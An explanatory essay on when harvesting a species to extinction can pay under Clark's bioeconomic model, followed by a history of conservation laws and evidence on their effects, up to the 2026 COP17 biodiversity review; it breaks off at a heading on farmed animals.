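Suppose for now that catching whales costs nothing, and consider one whale. If the owner kills it and invests the money, the investment earns *d* × *p* a year. If the owner spares it, the stock is one whale larger, which changes yearly growth by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve. The owner can then take F′(x) more whales each year, worth F′(x) × *p*. It pays to go on killing as long as the interest is worth more than the extra growth, and to stop when the two are equal. The price cancels out, which leaves

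F′(x) = d

For this growth curve, the most profitable stock is K/2 × (1 − d/r). If *d* is as high as *r*, that stock is zero, because even a tiny population with plenty of food grows no faster than *r*, and the money from selling it would grow at least as fast in the bank.

An invented whale stock has *r* = 5% and *K* = 150,000. Its owner keeps 60,000 whales at a discount rate of 1%, 30,000 at 3%, and none at 5% or more. The table shows the yearly income of an owner who starts with 75,000 whales, sells whales for $10,000 each, and earns interest at the discount rate.

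| Discount rate | Most profitable stock | Income with that stock | Income from keeping all 75,000 | Income from killing all 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | $19.5 million | $18.75 million | $7.5 million |
| 3% | 30,000 | $25.5 million | $18.75 million | $22.5 million |
| 5% | 0 | $37.5 million | $18.75 million | $37.5 million |

At 3% interest, for example, the owner sells 45,000 whales for $450 million, which earns $13.5 million a year. The other 30,000 whales increase by 1,200 a year, and selling the increase brings in another $12 million.

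The same rule can make a patient owner very protective. If the stock is below the target, the most profitable plan is to stop hunting until it recovers. An owner with a 1% discount rate who bought the last 20,000 of these whales would leave them alone for about 29 years.

According to an essay from the University of Houston, a company that had killed every blue whale in 1960 would now earn more in interest than it could by still whaling. The essay also describes a mine owner who lowers the price of ore by digging it all out at once, and anyone selling 75,000 whales would have the same problem. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) let the benefit from each animal vary with the size of the catch. They found that extinction could still be the best plan when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the initial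 stock was small. Killing off a species is therefore most likely to be profitable after people have depleted it.

### When the last whales are hard to find

Whalers usually spend more on each whale as whales become scarce. Let *c(x)* be the cost of catching one whale when *x* are alive. Every whale left in the sea makes the others slightly cheaper to catch, so sparing it earns a second return, and the rule becomes

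F′(x) − c′(x)F(x) / (p − c(x)) = d

Here c′(x) is the change in the catching cost when there is one more whale. It is negative, so subtracting it raises the return on sparing whales, and the owner keeps more of them than before.

Extinction now maximises profit only under two conditions:

- The last animal must sell for more than it costs to catch, or p > c(0).
- The discount rate must be high enough compared with the growth rate. If catching costs don't depend on the stock, any rate above *r* is enough. If they rise with rarity, a rate just above *r* may not be enough, but Munro and Sumaila cite Clark's result that any rate above 2*r* is, as long as the first condition holds.

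The figure of 2*r* makes sense because a recovering stock gains value in two ways. The number of whales rises, and so does the profit from each one, because whales become easier to find. If both grow at close to *r*, the value of the stock grows at almost twice that rate. With the invented stock, extinction is sure to pay only at discount rates above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, whether it pays depends on the costs.

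The first condition often fails. If halving the number of whales always doubles the cost of finding one, that cost rises without limit as the population shrinks, and nobody will pay to find the last whale. The condition is easier to meet for fish that swim in dense schools, since a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools remain. It is also easier to meet when hunters catch a rare species while pursuing others. *Primates in peril*, a review covering four countries, notes that such hunting can significantly reduce the rare species' numbers.

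Economists still disagree about how often owners would profit from extinction. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) describes an analysis by Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn of two tuna populations, a prawn and the orange roughy, a deep-sea fish. They found that larger stocks brought higher profits, because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that fears of private owners causing extinctions were "not baseless". In a comment with the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody could presume owners would cause extinction, even with a slow-growing species and a much higher discount rate.

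Part of the dispute is about how the catch depends on the amount of fishing and the amount of fish. Grafton's team used the formula *qE*^α*x*^β for the catch, where *E* is the amount of fishing, *x* is the amount of fish, *q* measures how easy the fish are to catch, and α and β show how strongly the catch responds to *E* and *x*. Clark's side then showed that extinction never pays in this model if α + β is greater than 1, but can pay at some prices, costs and discount rates if the sum is 1 or less. Munro and Sumaila report that Grafton's team itself estimated a sum of 1 for one of its fisheries.

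Grafton's team has good evidence that profit can favour conservation, but four working fisheries are a skewed sample, since a species that was profitable to wipe out would no longer have a fishery to study. Fraser, Roberts and Brock report in *The economics of species extinction* that many researchers doubt that hunting or fishing alone often causes extinction. One study found that the bounties Tasmania's government paid hunters were unlikely to have wiped out the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator. Extinction more often happens when people overhunt a species that is also losing its habitat.

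### What the owner cares about

So far the owner has valued living whales only as a source of whales to sell later. Suppose the owner also values each living whale at *a* dollars a year. Sparing a whale now brings in F′(x) × *p* plus *a*, and the rule becomes

F′(x) = d − a/p

With *d* at 5% and *a/p* at 2% ($200 a year for a whale that would sell for $10,000), the owner keeps 30,000 whales. Without the extra $200, the owner would keep none. At $1,000 a year, the owner stops hunting altogether.

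In this model, knowledge helps the owner find the best stock, but which stock is best depends on the owner's values. Better information can therefore lead an owner to kill whales. Suppose an owner with a 5% discount rate and no fondness for whales wrongly believes that *r* is 8%, and so keeps about 28,000. If a biologist then proves that *r* is only 5%, the owner has them all killed. If the owner had instead believed that *r* was 5% when it was really 8%, the biologist's correction would have saved the whales.

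Learning about whales might also make someone care about them more, which would raise *a*. The model takes the owner's values as given, so it leaves that possibility open. But it does show that profit-seeking and accurate information aren't always enough to protect a species, because Clark's owner can understand the whales perfectly and still profit most by killing them all.

Many people value the existence of whales they will never see, which economists call existence value. Munro and Sumaila expect private owners to give it little weight, because people enjoy the benefit whether or not they pay for it. If 100 million people would each give a dollar a year to keep the whales in the invented example alive, the total of $100 million would far exceed the $37.5 million a year the owner makes by killing them, but the owner receives none of it. Munro and Sumaila also think it reasonable to assume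 that society discounts the future less steeply than a private owner does. A government with the same information could therefore choose to keep whales that a company would kill.

For land animals, *a* can be negative. Fraser and colleagues describe how the economist Timothy Swanson extended Clark's model in 1994 to animals such as elephants, which need land that people could use for something else. At a discount rate of 3%, the owner of a land species with the same growth rate as the invented whales would keep some animals. But if each animal occupies land that could otherwise earn 2% of the animal's price every year, the stock has to return 5%, and the owner keeps none. Swanson wrote that such a species "will be seen as an inferior asset". The owner may not need to hunt it, because clearing the land has the same effect.

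### When nobody owns the whales

Clark's owner at least has a reason to think about next year. The economist H. Scott Gordon had earlier studied fisheries that anyone could enter, after the Canadian government asked him why fishermen were so poor. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he traced both their poverty and the depletion of fish to the fish being common property.

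Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, gives a short version of Gordon's model. New boats join as long as hunting makes money, and the stock falls until it no longer does. If a week's hunting costs *w* and a boat catches *q* × *x* whales in that time, hunting stops paying when

x = w/(pq)

Suppose a week at sea costs $40,000 and a boat catches one whale a week for every 5,000 in the ocean. At $10,000 a whale, the crew needs four whales to break even, so the stock settles at 20,000. If the price doubles, the crew needs only two, and the stock falls to 10,000. Here a higher price shrinks the stock that future catches depend on, whereas it normally encourages producers to expand.

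Every captain may know all this and still gain by taking more. If twenty companies share the catch equally and one of them spares a whale, that whale adds at most 5% of a whale a year to the total catch. The company that spared it can expect a twentieth of that, a return of 0.25% a year, so even a company with a 1% discount rate does better by killing the whale. A captain who spares it out of kindness gives up $10,000, and another boat may kill it anyway.

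Granting ownership can end this race. Fraser and colleagues give the example of the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama that hunters almost exterminated in the high Andes. Hunting bans started the recovery. Local communities then gained the right to shear the animals and sell the valuable fibre, which gave them a reason to keep vicuñas alive. Ownership worked well here partly because the income came from living animals, and a vicuña that people can shear again has a positive *a*.

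### Prices that rise with rarity

In Gordon's model, the rising cost of finding animals eventually protects the last ones. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, show how this protection fails if buyers pay more for rare species. In the invented whale hunt, catching a whale costs $20,000 when 10,000 are left and $40,000 when 5,000 are left. If buyers always pay $10,000, the boats stop hunting long before the stock falls to 10,000. But if collectors pay $25,000 when 10,000 are left and $60,000 when 5,000 are left, the profit on each whale rises from $5,000 to $20,000 as the stock shrinks. The stock can settle at a stable level above some tipping point, but below it hunters drive the species to extinction.

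Something like this happened to the Chinese bahaba, a large fish whose swim bladder people use in traditional medicine. In the 1990s fishermen caught fewer than six a year, less than 1% of the catch in the 1960s, yet 100 to 200 boats still looked for them. By 2001 a bladder could sell for seven times its weight in gold.

Courchamp and colleagues also compared the prices of hunting trips for 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives. Operators charged more for rarer animals, even after allowing for trophy size. Comparing different species doesn't prove that the price of hunting any one species will rise as that species declines, and Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not proof.

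Even an official warning can attract buyers. Courchamp and colleagues studied 133 species that the main treaty on wildlife trade had moved to its strictest category. No illegal trade had ever been reported in 44 of them. Of the other 89, 23 showed a marked peak in illegal trade around the time of the change. Poachers could have learned of the change up to a year ahead, though some of the peaks may have come from dealers stocking up before the stricter rules took effect. The other 66 species showed no such peak, so a warning does not always attract buyers, but it is dangerous for a valuable species that nobody can guard.

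### Tourism and uncertainty

Living animals can earn money, and Fraser and colleagues think tourism can sometimes reverse a threat of extinction. In Clark's model, ticket sales count towards *a* just as affection does, so an owner who loves whales and one who sells boat trips may keep the same number. But a few hundred whales near a harbour may satisfy tourists, which gives the owner little reason to keep thousands more out at sea. The boats can also harm the whales. Courchamp and colleagues cite a study of killer whales in the eastern North Pacific, where by 2001 there were more commercial whale-watching boats than whales. Years with more boats tended to come before years with fewer whales, although that doesn't prove the boats were responsible.

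Real owners also have to act without knowing everything, and they can't undo an extinction. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Fraser and colleagues give the example of someone who drains a wetland, later learns that it was more valuable than it seemed, and finds that restoring it costs more than keeping it would have.

Keeping some of a species alive for possible future uses can cost its owner very little. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner of the 75,000 hypothetical whales makes $750 million by killing them all. Keeping 3,000 alive and selling only their yearly increase would leave the owner just $600,000 worse off in present value. Even a small chance that whales will one day provide a valuable medicine could justify that loss. At 10%, keeping the same 3,000 whales would cost the owner about $15 million, so the chance would have to be higher or the medicine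 more valuable.

Other kinds of uncertainty make killing more attractive. An owner with a 3% discount rate would normally keep 30,000 of these whales. If the owner also faces a 2% chance each year of losing them all to disease or government seizure, the owner should act as if the discount rate were 5% and sell every whale while it is still possible.

The possibility of undiscovered uses protects a species only until it is ruled out. If researchers showed that the 3,000 whales had nothing to offer medicine, an owner who cared only about profit would have no reason left to keep them.

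## Where did conservation law come from, and how much has it saved?

A law can protect animals even from people who care only about profit. Suppose a whale sells for $10,000, the fine for killing one is $150,000, and inspectors detect one killing in ten. The average fine per whale killed is then $15,000. A whaler who compares these figures will leave whales alone, even without learning more about them or caring more for them.

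But lawmakers need a reason to impose the fine, and their reasons affect which animals they protect. Over the past century and a half they have responded to science, sympathy, campaigns and money, in a mix that varied a good deal from law to law.

### Britain's seabirds

By the 1860s, railways were bringing day-trippers to the Yorkshire coast, who shot the seabirds nesting on the cliffs at Flamborough Head from boats. Some did it for sport, and others sold the feathers to hat makers. Many chicks starved after their parents were shot. Alfred Newton, who had failed to find a living great auk ten years earlier, told a scientific meeting in 1868 that a woman who wore such plumes "bears the murderer's brand on her forehead". Clergymen and landowners near Flamborough formed an association to protect the birds, and Christopher Sykes, a local member of Parliament, introduced a bill in 1869.

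Supporters of the bill appealed to self-interest as well as pity. Gulls ate grubs on farmland, flocks of birds helped fishermen find shoals, and the birds' cries warned sailors in fog that cliffs were near. None of this was new science, and people already knew that orphaned chicks died. Newton's contribution was the warning that people could exterminate a species within their own lifetimes. Henry Cowles argues in *A Victorian Extinction* (2013) that Newton kept this concern for species separate from the campaign against cruelty, which was about individual animals.

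The Act of 1869 banned the killing of most seabirds between April and August. It did not protect their eggs, which local men climbed down the cliffs to collect and sell, and it exempted St Kilda, a remote Scottish island whose people lived largely on seabirds. The ban therefore mostly hurt holiday shooters, who could find other amusements, and hat makers, who could use other materials.

### Game birds and fur seals

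Several American states had hunting laws by the late nineteenth century, but a hunter could break them and sell the birds in another state. The Lacey Act of 1900 made it a federal offence to carry illegally killed wildlife across state lines. Its sponsor, the Iowa congressman John Lacey, told the House of Representatives that the passenger pigeon, once among the most numerous birds in the world, had already disappeared. The last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. In 2008 Congress extended the Act to timber illegally cut abroad, which deals with a small part of the harm that rich countries cause through their imports.

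The law protecting the northern fur seal came from a bargain over money. The United States owned the Pribilof Islands in the North Pacific, where most of the seals breed, and leased out the right to kill them there. Canadian and Japanese crews shot them at sea. One male mates with dozens of females, so hunters on land could take young males without reducing the number of births. Hunters at sea could not tell the sexes apart, so they killed nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on the islands. They also lost many of the seals they shot because the bodies sank. The herd fell from perhaps two million in the 1860s to below 300,000 by 1910.

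American, British and Canadian experts met in 1897 and agreed on most of the facts about the fur seals, including their decline. Their governments took another fourteen years to agree on a treaty. The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 banned hunting the seals at sea, and in return the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins from their islands to Japan and another 15% to Canada.

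All of them could gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose two countries each make $100,000 a year from sealing at sea, while the owner of the islands makes $200,000 from a shrinking herd. If the hunt at sea stops, the herd recovers and the island harvest is eventually worth $1 million a year. The two countries each receive 15% of that, or $150,000, and the owner keeps $700,000. The captains who raced to kill the last whales could not make such a bargain, because whales do not gather on an island that one government can guard.

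The Pribilof herd grew to well over a million by the middle of the twentieth century. Biologists had worked out how to hunt the seals without reducing the herd, and activists such as the artist Henry Wood Elliott had kept the issue before Congress for years. But the governments of the sealing countries had understood the problem since 1897, and the share of the skins gave them a reason to act. They limited sealing in order to profit from it, and the island hunt continued for decades.

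### The laws of 1973

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 came from a change in public feeling rather than from any single discovery. Biologists had been documenting declines for decades, and weaker laws of 1966 and 1969 had already created an official list of endangered species. By 1973, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had sold widely, and about 20 million Americans had joined the first Earth Day in 1970. President Nixon also wanted the votes of people who cared about the environment. The Senate passed its bill by 92 to 0, and the House of Representatives passed a similar one by 390 to 12.

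The law passed by those margins partly because members expected it to impose few burdens. The legal scholar Shannon Petersen concludes in *Congress and Charismatic Megafauna* (1999) that most of them thought they were protecting impressive animals such as eagles, bears and whales. Few noticed that the text also protected obscure fish and plants, or that it barred federal agencies from any project likely to wipe out a listed species. Industries that later fought the Act did little to oppose it at the time.

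Cheap substitutes played a small part. Manufacturers had to find replacements for sperm whale oil only after the government had moved to end imports, over objections from companies that used it as a lubricant.

The same year, governments meeting in Washington agreed on CITES, the treaty on international trade in wildlife. It bans nearly all commercial trade in the most endangered species and requires permits for many others. It does not cover habitat or sales within a country, and a government can enter a reservation to exempt itself from the rules on a particular species.

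Governments have often been slow to act on published evidence that trade threatens a species. Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species*, examined 958 species that the IUCN Red List had identified as threatened partly by international trade. CITES did not cover 28% of them. Many others gained protection only years after the Red List identified the danger. A CITES listing needs the votes of two-thirds of the governments present, and some of those governments profit from the trade.

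### How to estimate what would have happened otherwise

The benefit of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually by finding a similar place or species that did not receive the same protection.

Suppose wardens start to guard a valley with 500 frogs, and ten years later 400 remain. Over the same decade, the number of frogs in a similar valley without wardens falls from 500 to 200. Comparing the two valleys suggests that the wardens saved 200 frogs, even though the decline in the guarded valley, taken alone, suggests that they failed.

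The comparison misleads if the valleys already differed. If the government put its wardens in a valley too steep to farm, many of those 200 frogs would have survived anyway. Governments do tend to protect land that few people want. Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation*, compared protected forest in Costa Rica with unprotected forest on land with similar features, such as slope and distance from roads. They estimated that farmers and loggers would have cleared about a tenth of the protected forest had it been left unprotected. Comparisons that ignored these features overestimated the benefit by more than 65%.

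The broadest test of this kind is *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), by Langhammer and colleagues. They combined 186 studies containing 665 trials, each of which compared a conservation measure with doing nothing. The measures included removing invasive species, restoring habitat and creating reserves. The species or habitat improved compared with doing nothing in about 45% of the trials, and declined but more slowly in about another 21%. In the Congo Basin, for instance, deforestation was 74% lower in logging concessions with a forest management plan than in those without one.

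The remaining third of trials found no such benefit, and some measures backfired for particular animals. Seahorses became scarcer in protected waters near Sydney, apparently because protection had increased the number of their predators.

These results are good evidence that people can help wild species when they try, but weaker evidence about the average conservation project, since researchers are more likely to study well-funded projects, often in rich countries, and journals may prefer to publish successes. They also test measures on the ground rather than laws, and a government can pass a law against invasive predators without ever removing any.

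### Extinctions that people prevented

Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, relied on expert estimates because an experiment would require leaving some endangered species unprotected as a control group. They picked out species that had been close to extinction at some point since 1993 and gave experts a summary of each one's numbers, threats and conservation measures. The experts independently estimated the probability that the species would have died out if conservation had stopped. They then saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

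The study concluded that conservation prevented the extinction of 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species from 1993 to 2020, or 28 to 48 species in total. The estimate depends on how confident the specialists had to be before a species counted as saved. Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species died out or probably did. Without conservation there would have been 43 to 63 extinctions, which is 2.9 to 4.2 times as many.

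Expert estimates of this kind can be too high or too low. Specialists who have spent years working on a species may find it hard to believe that it would have survived without them. They also have to guess what other people would have done, such as whether a zoo would have bred a rare parrot if a charity had not. Showing the specialists one another's answers corrects for individual mistakes, but not for a bias they all share.

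On the other hand, the method leaves out species that conservation kept from becoming so rare. It also covers only birds and mammals. The estimate of 28 to 48 species is reasonable for those two groups, but we can't infer much from it about what conservation has done for snails or beetles.

The University of Cambridge's *Conservation efforts are bringing species back from the brink* describes a review of Red List data on more than 67,000 animal species. The review found that targeted conservation work had brought many of them back from near extinction, including the Iberian lynx and the European bison. But most species have had no such help, and the university also reports that six times as many were declining as improving.

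### The record of the Endangered Species Act

Supporters of the Endangered Species Act often say that it has saved 99% of the species it covers. The figure comes from *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald et al., 2019). Most of the researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which often sues to enforce the law. They found only four species that had certainly died out after being listed, and another 22 that possibly had. They excluded 71 others that had probably disappeared before the government listed them.

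The 99% figure is accurate but doesn't measure the law's effect, since many listed species would have survived the past few decades without it. To allow for this, Greenwald and colleagues assumed that a listed species without protection has about a two in three chance of dying out within a century. On that assumption, the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. If the true risk was half as high, the number would also fall by about half, so the estimate is no more reliable than the assumed risk, which is a guess about species in general.

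Critics prefer to count recoveries. Of well over 1,500 listed species, only a few dozen have come off the list because they recovered. This is also a poor measure, because a plant with thirty specimens left may need a century to recover even with perfect care.

Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2007), in *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, tried to estimate more directly what would have happened to listed species without listing. They matched listed species with similar unlisted ones and compared how each group's prospects changed over about a decade. Listed species that received substantial government money did better than their matches. Those that received little did worse, on average, than if the government had not listed them. Matching can't rule out that officials listed species already heading for trouble, but listing alone could plausibly do harm, because it gives landowners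 a reason to get rid of the animal or its habitat before anyone finds it.

Lueck and Michael (2003) found evidence in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* that the law led some landowners to destroy habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the south-eastern United States, and a landowner who has one may not be allowed to cut those trees. In North Carolina, owners whose land was closer to known colonies were more likely to log their pines, and cut them younger. They knew where the birds were and what they needed, and used that knowledge to keep the birds away. The government later offered "safe harbor" agreements, which promise owners who improve habitat that they will face no extra restrictions if more birds arrive.

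Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, calculated that funding per listed species fell by nearly half between 1985 and 2020. They also found that most species had very small populations by the time they were listed, and that officials often took far longer than the two years the law allows to decide on a petition to list a species. Most of the money goes to a few animals. According to a 2023 Associated Press analysis, about half of roughly $1.2 billion a year went to salmon and steelhead trout, while the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020.

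People also eat salmon and fish for it, and several tribes have treaty rights to catch it. Congress gave the snail and the salmon the same kind of legal protection in 1973, but spending still follows people's interests and affections.

### How the Arabian oryx came back

The Arabian oryx is a useful test because it is unusually clear what would have happened without conservation. Hunters in motor vehicles had chased this white desert antelope across the Arabian Peninsula, and the last wild one was shot in 1972, according to Scientific American's *Arabian Oryx Makes History as First Species to Be Upgraded*. Without a reintroduction, there would be none in the wild today.

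Conservationists had prepared for this ten years earlier. In 1962 the Fauna Preservation Society, a British charity, sent an expedition to what is now eastern Yemen to catch some of the last survivors, and it brought back three. These joined others from London Zoo, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to form a "world herd" of nine at the zoo in Phoenix, Arizona, where the climate suited them. Their descendants, along with animals from private collections in the Gulf, were used for the later releases, which began in Oman in 1982.

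By June 2011 the wild population had reached 1,000 (Scoop, *A grain of hope in the desert*, 2011), and the IUCN moved the oryx from Endangered to Vulnerable. It was the first species to recover this far after going extinct in the wild. Its status improved again in December 2026, to Near Threatened. According to Hooray News, wild oryx now live in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, and Jordan plans a new introduction.

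The size of the Arabian oryx's recovery depends on which animals one counts. The IUCN puts the wild population at just over 1,200 mature animals, but *Arabian oryx upgraded to near-threatened status after decades of Saudi conservation* (Hameed, 2026) gives about 3,064 in Saudi Arabia alone, in 11 reintroduced populations. Young animals probably account for part of the gap, and the IUCN may also have excluded herds that depend on fences and feeding.

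It is less clear whether the oryx would have gone extinct without conservation. Rulers and wealthy families in the Gulf already kept oryx, so some would probably have survived in captivity without the 1962 expedition. It is safer to credit conservation with returning the oryx to the desert than with saving it from extinction.

This depended on knowledge, because breeders had to manage a tiny herd without too much inbreeding. Hameed reports that the Saudi populations retain more than 90% of the species' genetic diversity. But breeding could not protect the animals after their release. Oman's herd grew to about 450 by 1996, when poachers began catching live oryx to sell to private collectors. By 2007 only about 65 were left, with perhaps four breeding pairs. The Omani government then cut the sanctuary's area by 90% to look for oil, and UNESCO removed the sanctuary from its World Heritage List,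 the first site it had ever removed.

Omani officials knew as much about the oryx in 2007 as in 1996, and probably more. The herd collapsed because collectors paid for the animals and the rangers could not stop the trade. The species survived because breeders had kept animals in several countries.

### The 2020 and 2030 targets

A few governments worked to save the oryx, and almost all have promised to conserve wildlife in general. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which countries signed at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, now has 196 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The convention commits its members to conserve living things and use them sustainably, but has no penalty for those that don't.

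In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan, and set twenty targets for 2020. These included preventing the extinction of known threatened species, halving the loss of natural habitats, and ending or reforming harmful subsidies. The convention's final review in 2020 found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partly met six. By then, only about half of the members had set national targets in line with the global ones, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026).

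Governments tried again in December 2022 with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030 and four broader goals for 2050. Its best-known target is to conserve 30% of the world's land and sea. This time governments also agreed to a common reporting system and a collective review halfway through.

That review took place in October 2026 in Yerevan, Armenia, at COP17, the seventeenth conference of the convention's members. The report prepared for it found that the world was off track. Nearly 90% of the members had set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets they assessed were on course, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026).

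The July draft of the review gave each global target an overall score between 0 and 1. Half of the score came from the scope of countries' own targets and how countries rated their own progress, and half came from measured indicators. The table below covers seven of the 23 targets.

| Target for 2030 | National targets on track or achieved | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the effects of climate change on wildlife (8) | 43% | 0.75 |
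| Make use of and trade in wild species sustainable (5) | 42% | 0.67 |
| Share data and knowledge (21) | 44% | 0.63 |
| Conserve 30% of land and sea (3) | 50% | 0.38 |
| Halt extinctions that people cause (4) | 36% | 0.25 |
| Cut harmful subsidies (18) | 26% | 0.17 |
| Raise money for biodiversity (19) | 33% | 0.13 |

Governments have therefore made more progress on sharing knowledge than on paying for protection or ending payments that cause damage. The scores are rough, so this difference is only suggestive. The draft also reports that few countries have all the data they need and that a lack of information is holding back progress.

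Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, writes that the world is on course to meet one target, number 8, on climate change. That is generous, because only 18% of countries gave figures for it and, according to the review, no target presents a fully positive picture.

For the extinction target, by contrast, *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that 70% of countries have national targets covering at least half of what it requires, but that key indicators put progress towards the global target at 0%. That figure is an average score for trends, so some species may still have been saved. Laws passed since 2022 have also had little time to work, and the CBD Secretariat says it is too early to detect their effects on wildlife. The review is therefore better evidence of what governments have done than of how animals are faring.

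### Subsidies and the missing money

Governments also pay people to do things that harm wildlife. Fuel subsidies keep fishing boats at sea when the catch alone would not cover their costs, and some farm payments reward clearing land. In the model of open-access hunting, a subsidy has the same effect as a lower cost per trip, so fishing stays profitable even when fewer fish are left.

Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* (2026) cites United Nations Environment Programme estimates that governments spent $2.4 trillion on environmentally harmful subsidies in 2023. Private companies and investors put another $4.9 trillion into harmful activities, while $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions", such as restoring wetlands to control floods.

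UN News (2026) repeats the slogan that the world spends $30 on destroying nature for every $1 on protecting it. The ratio comes from dividing $7.3 trillion by $220 billion, which gives 33. The slogan is too strong, because few people who invest in a power station or a mine are paying to destroy nature, and the damage per dollar varies. But even if the figure for public subsidies is far too high, the subsidies are large enough to matter, and governments control that money directly.

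The framework's target is to cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, roughly a fifth of UNEP's total. Countries were supposed to identify these subsidies by 2025, but according to the review, they apparently missed that date. Many governments have set targets for rewarding good behaviour, but far fewer have promised to end harmful subsidies.

The obstacle is mostly political, according to Nathalie Olsen, the UNEP report's lead author, cited in Global Issues' *Big Nature-Based Finance Turnaround Needed to Restore, Protect Ecosystems* (2026). Fishing fleet owners who lose a fuel subsidy know exactly how much they have lost and who took it away. The benefit of more fish is spread over everyone, including people not yet born, and few voters will notice it.

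Under the framework, developed countries also promised to help raise international funding for biodiversity in poorer countries to at least $20 billion a year by 2025. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) reported that the review found they had failed. According to the more cautious July draft, the world had "likely" missed the milestone, but nobody could be certain until countries reported all their figures for 2024 and 2025.

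At Yerevan, some developed countries wanted more governments to contribute. The convention obliges only developed countries to pay, though others may do so voluntarily. CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new funding, including $500 million for a Species Recovery Alliance. Even if it all arrived in one year, it would be a tenth of the annual pledge.

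The conference also agreed on the "Yerevan Pathway", which sets priorities for the next four years, including cutting harmful subsidies, but no new targets. In her *Closing statement by the Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity* (CBD Secretariat, 2026), Astrid Schomaker listed "the misalignment between ambition and action" among the problems countries now had to confront.

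The High Seas Treaty, which governments adopted in 2023, took effect on 17 January 2026. It creates the first general procedure for setting up protected areas in the open ocean outside any country's waters. Gianna Minton, a whale specialist whom Nitnaware quotes, thinks the treaty could build on the sei whale's recovery if the new areas cover the routes whales travel and the places where they feed and breed.

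The treaty does not protect any place yet. Its members must agree on each protected area at their conferences, and the first conference is due within a year of the treaty taking effect. If they cannot reach consensus, they can create an area by a three-quarters vote, but a member that objects on certain grounds is not bound by that area's rules. Existing fisheries organisations also keep their authority over fishing. The countries with the most to lose from the whaling commission's decisions used a similar right to object.

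### Laws that governments can undo

A law passed in a moment of sympathy can keep protecting animals after the sympathy has gone, and can also protect animals that people never cared about. In the 1970s, biologists found a small fish called the snail darter in a Tennessee river where a federal agency had almost finished building the Tellico Dam. The fish had no commercial value, and few people cared about it. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam, ruling that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost".

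Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the Act. The committee examined Tellico and unanimously refused, partly because the dam was a poor investment even with most of it built. In 1979 members of Congress who supported the dam added an exemption to a spending bill, and the agency flooded the valley. Nobody had discovered that the fish was safe there. (Biologists moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere, so it survived. A genetic study in 2025 concluded that it was never a separate species.)

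Congress did something similar in 2011, when it used another spending bill to remove grey wolves in most of the northern Rocky Mountains from the endangered list and bar courts from reviewing the decision. The wolves had by then met the government's recovery goals, so there was a reasonable scientific case for this. But Congress made the decision by a political vote, and could do the same to a species that had not recovered.

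A government can also weaken the Act without Congress amending it. The Act forbids people to "harm" a listed animal, and since 1975 federal rules have defined harm to include destroying habitat when that kills or injures the animals living there. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed to delete it, although ecologists had not found that wild animals could live without habitat. That November it proposed four more changes. One would end the Fish and Wildlife Service's automatic protection of species newly listed as threatened, so officials would have to write separate rules for each one.

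Reversals of this kind, like Mexico's reduction of its gillnet ban for the vaquita, are common around the world. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) counted 3,749 occasions between 1892 and 2018 on which governments in 73 countries weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, almost the area of France, and relaxed the rules over a further 1.66 million. About 62% were connected with industrial projects such as mines, dams and large farms. Some may have been sensible, because governments sometimes return land to the people who lived there or exchange a poor site for a better one.

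A government can repeal a conservation law even if people know as much as they did when it passed. A later government can restore the law, but not a species that died out in the meantime. If there is a 2% chance each year that protection lapses long enough for people to kill the last animals, the species has about a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98^100). Halving the yearly risk to 1% raises that to about 37%.

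## Has learning about animal minds changed how farmed animals are treated?

Chickens are in no danger of dying out, because anyone who makes money from them has a reason to keep breeding them. In Colin Clark's model, an owner can profit from wiping out a species if it multiplies more slowly than money grows in the bank, but chickens multiply far faster. A meat chicken reaches about 2.5 kilograms and goes to slaughter at five or six weeks old, according to *A Lifetime of Suffering*, a policy brief from the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy.

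Population size is a sensible measure of how people treat whales, but it would misleadingly rank chickens among the best-treated birds on Earth. The trade in meat and eggs keeps chickens from dying out, but it also rewards farmers for fitting more birds into each shed. Since farmed animals are not at risk of extinction, the test is whether people treat them better after learning what they can feel.

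### The number of farmed animals

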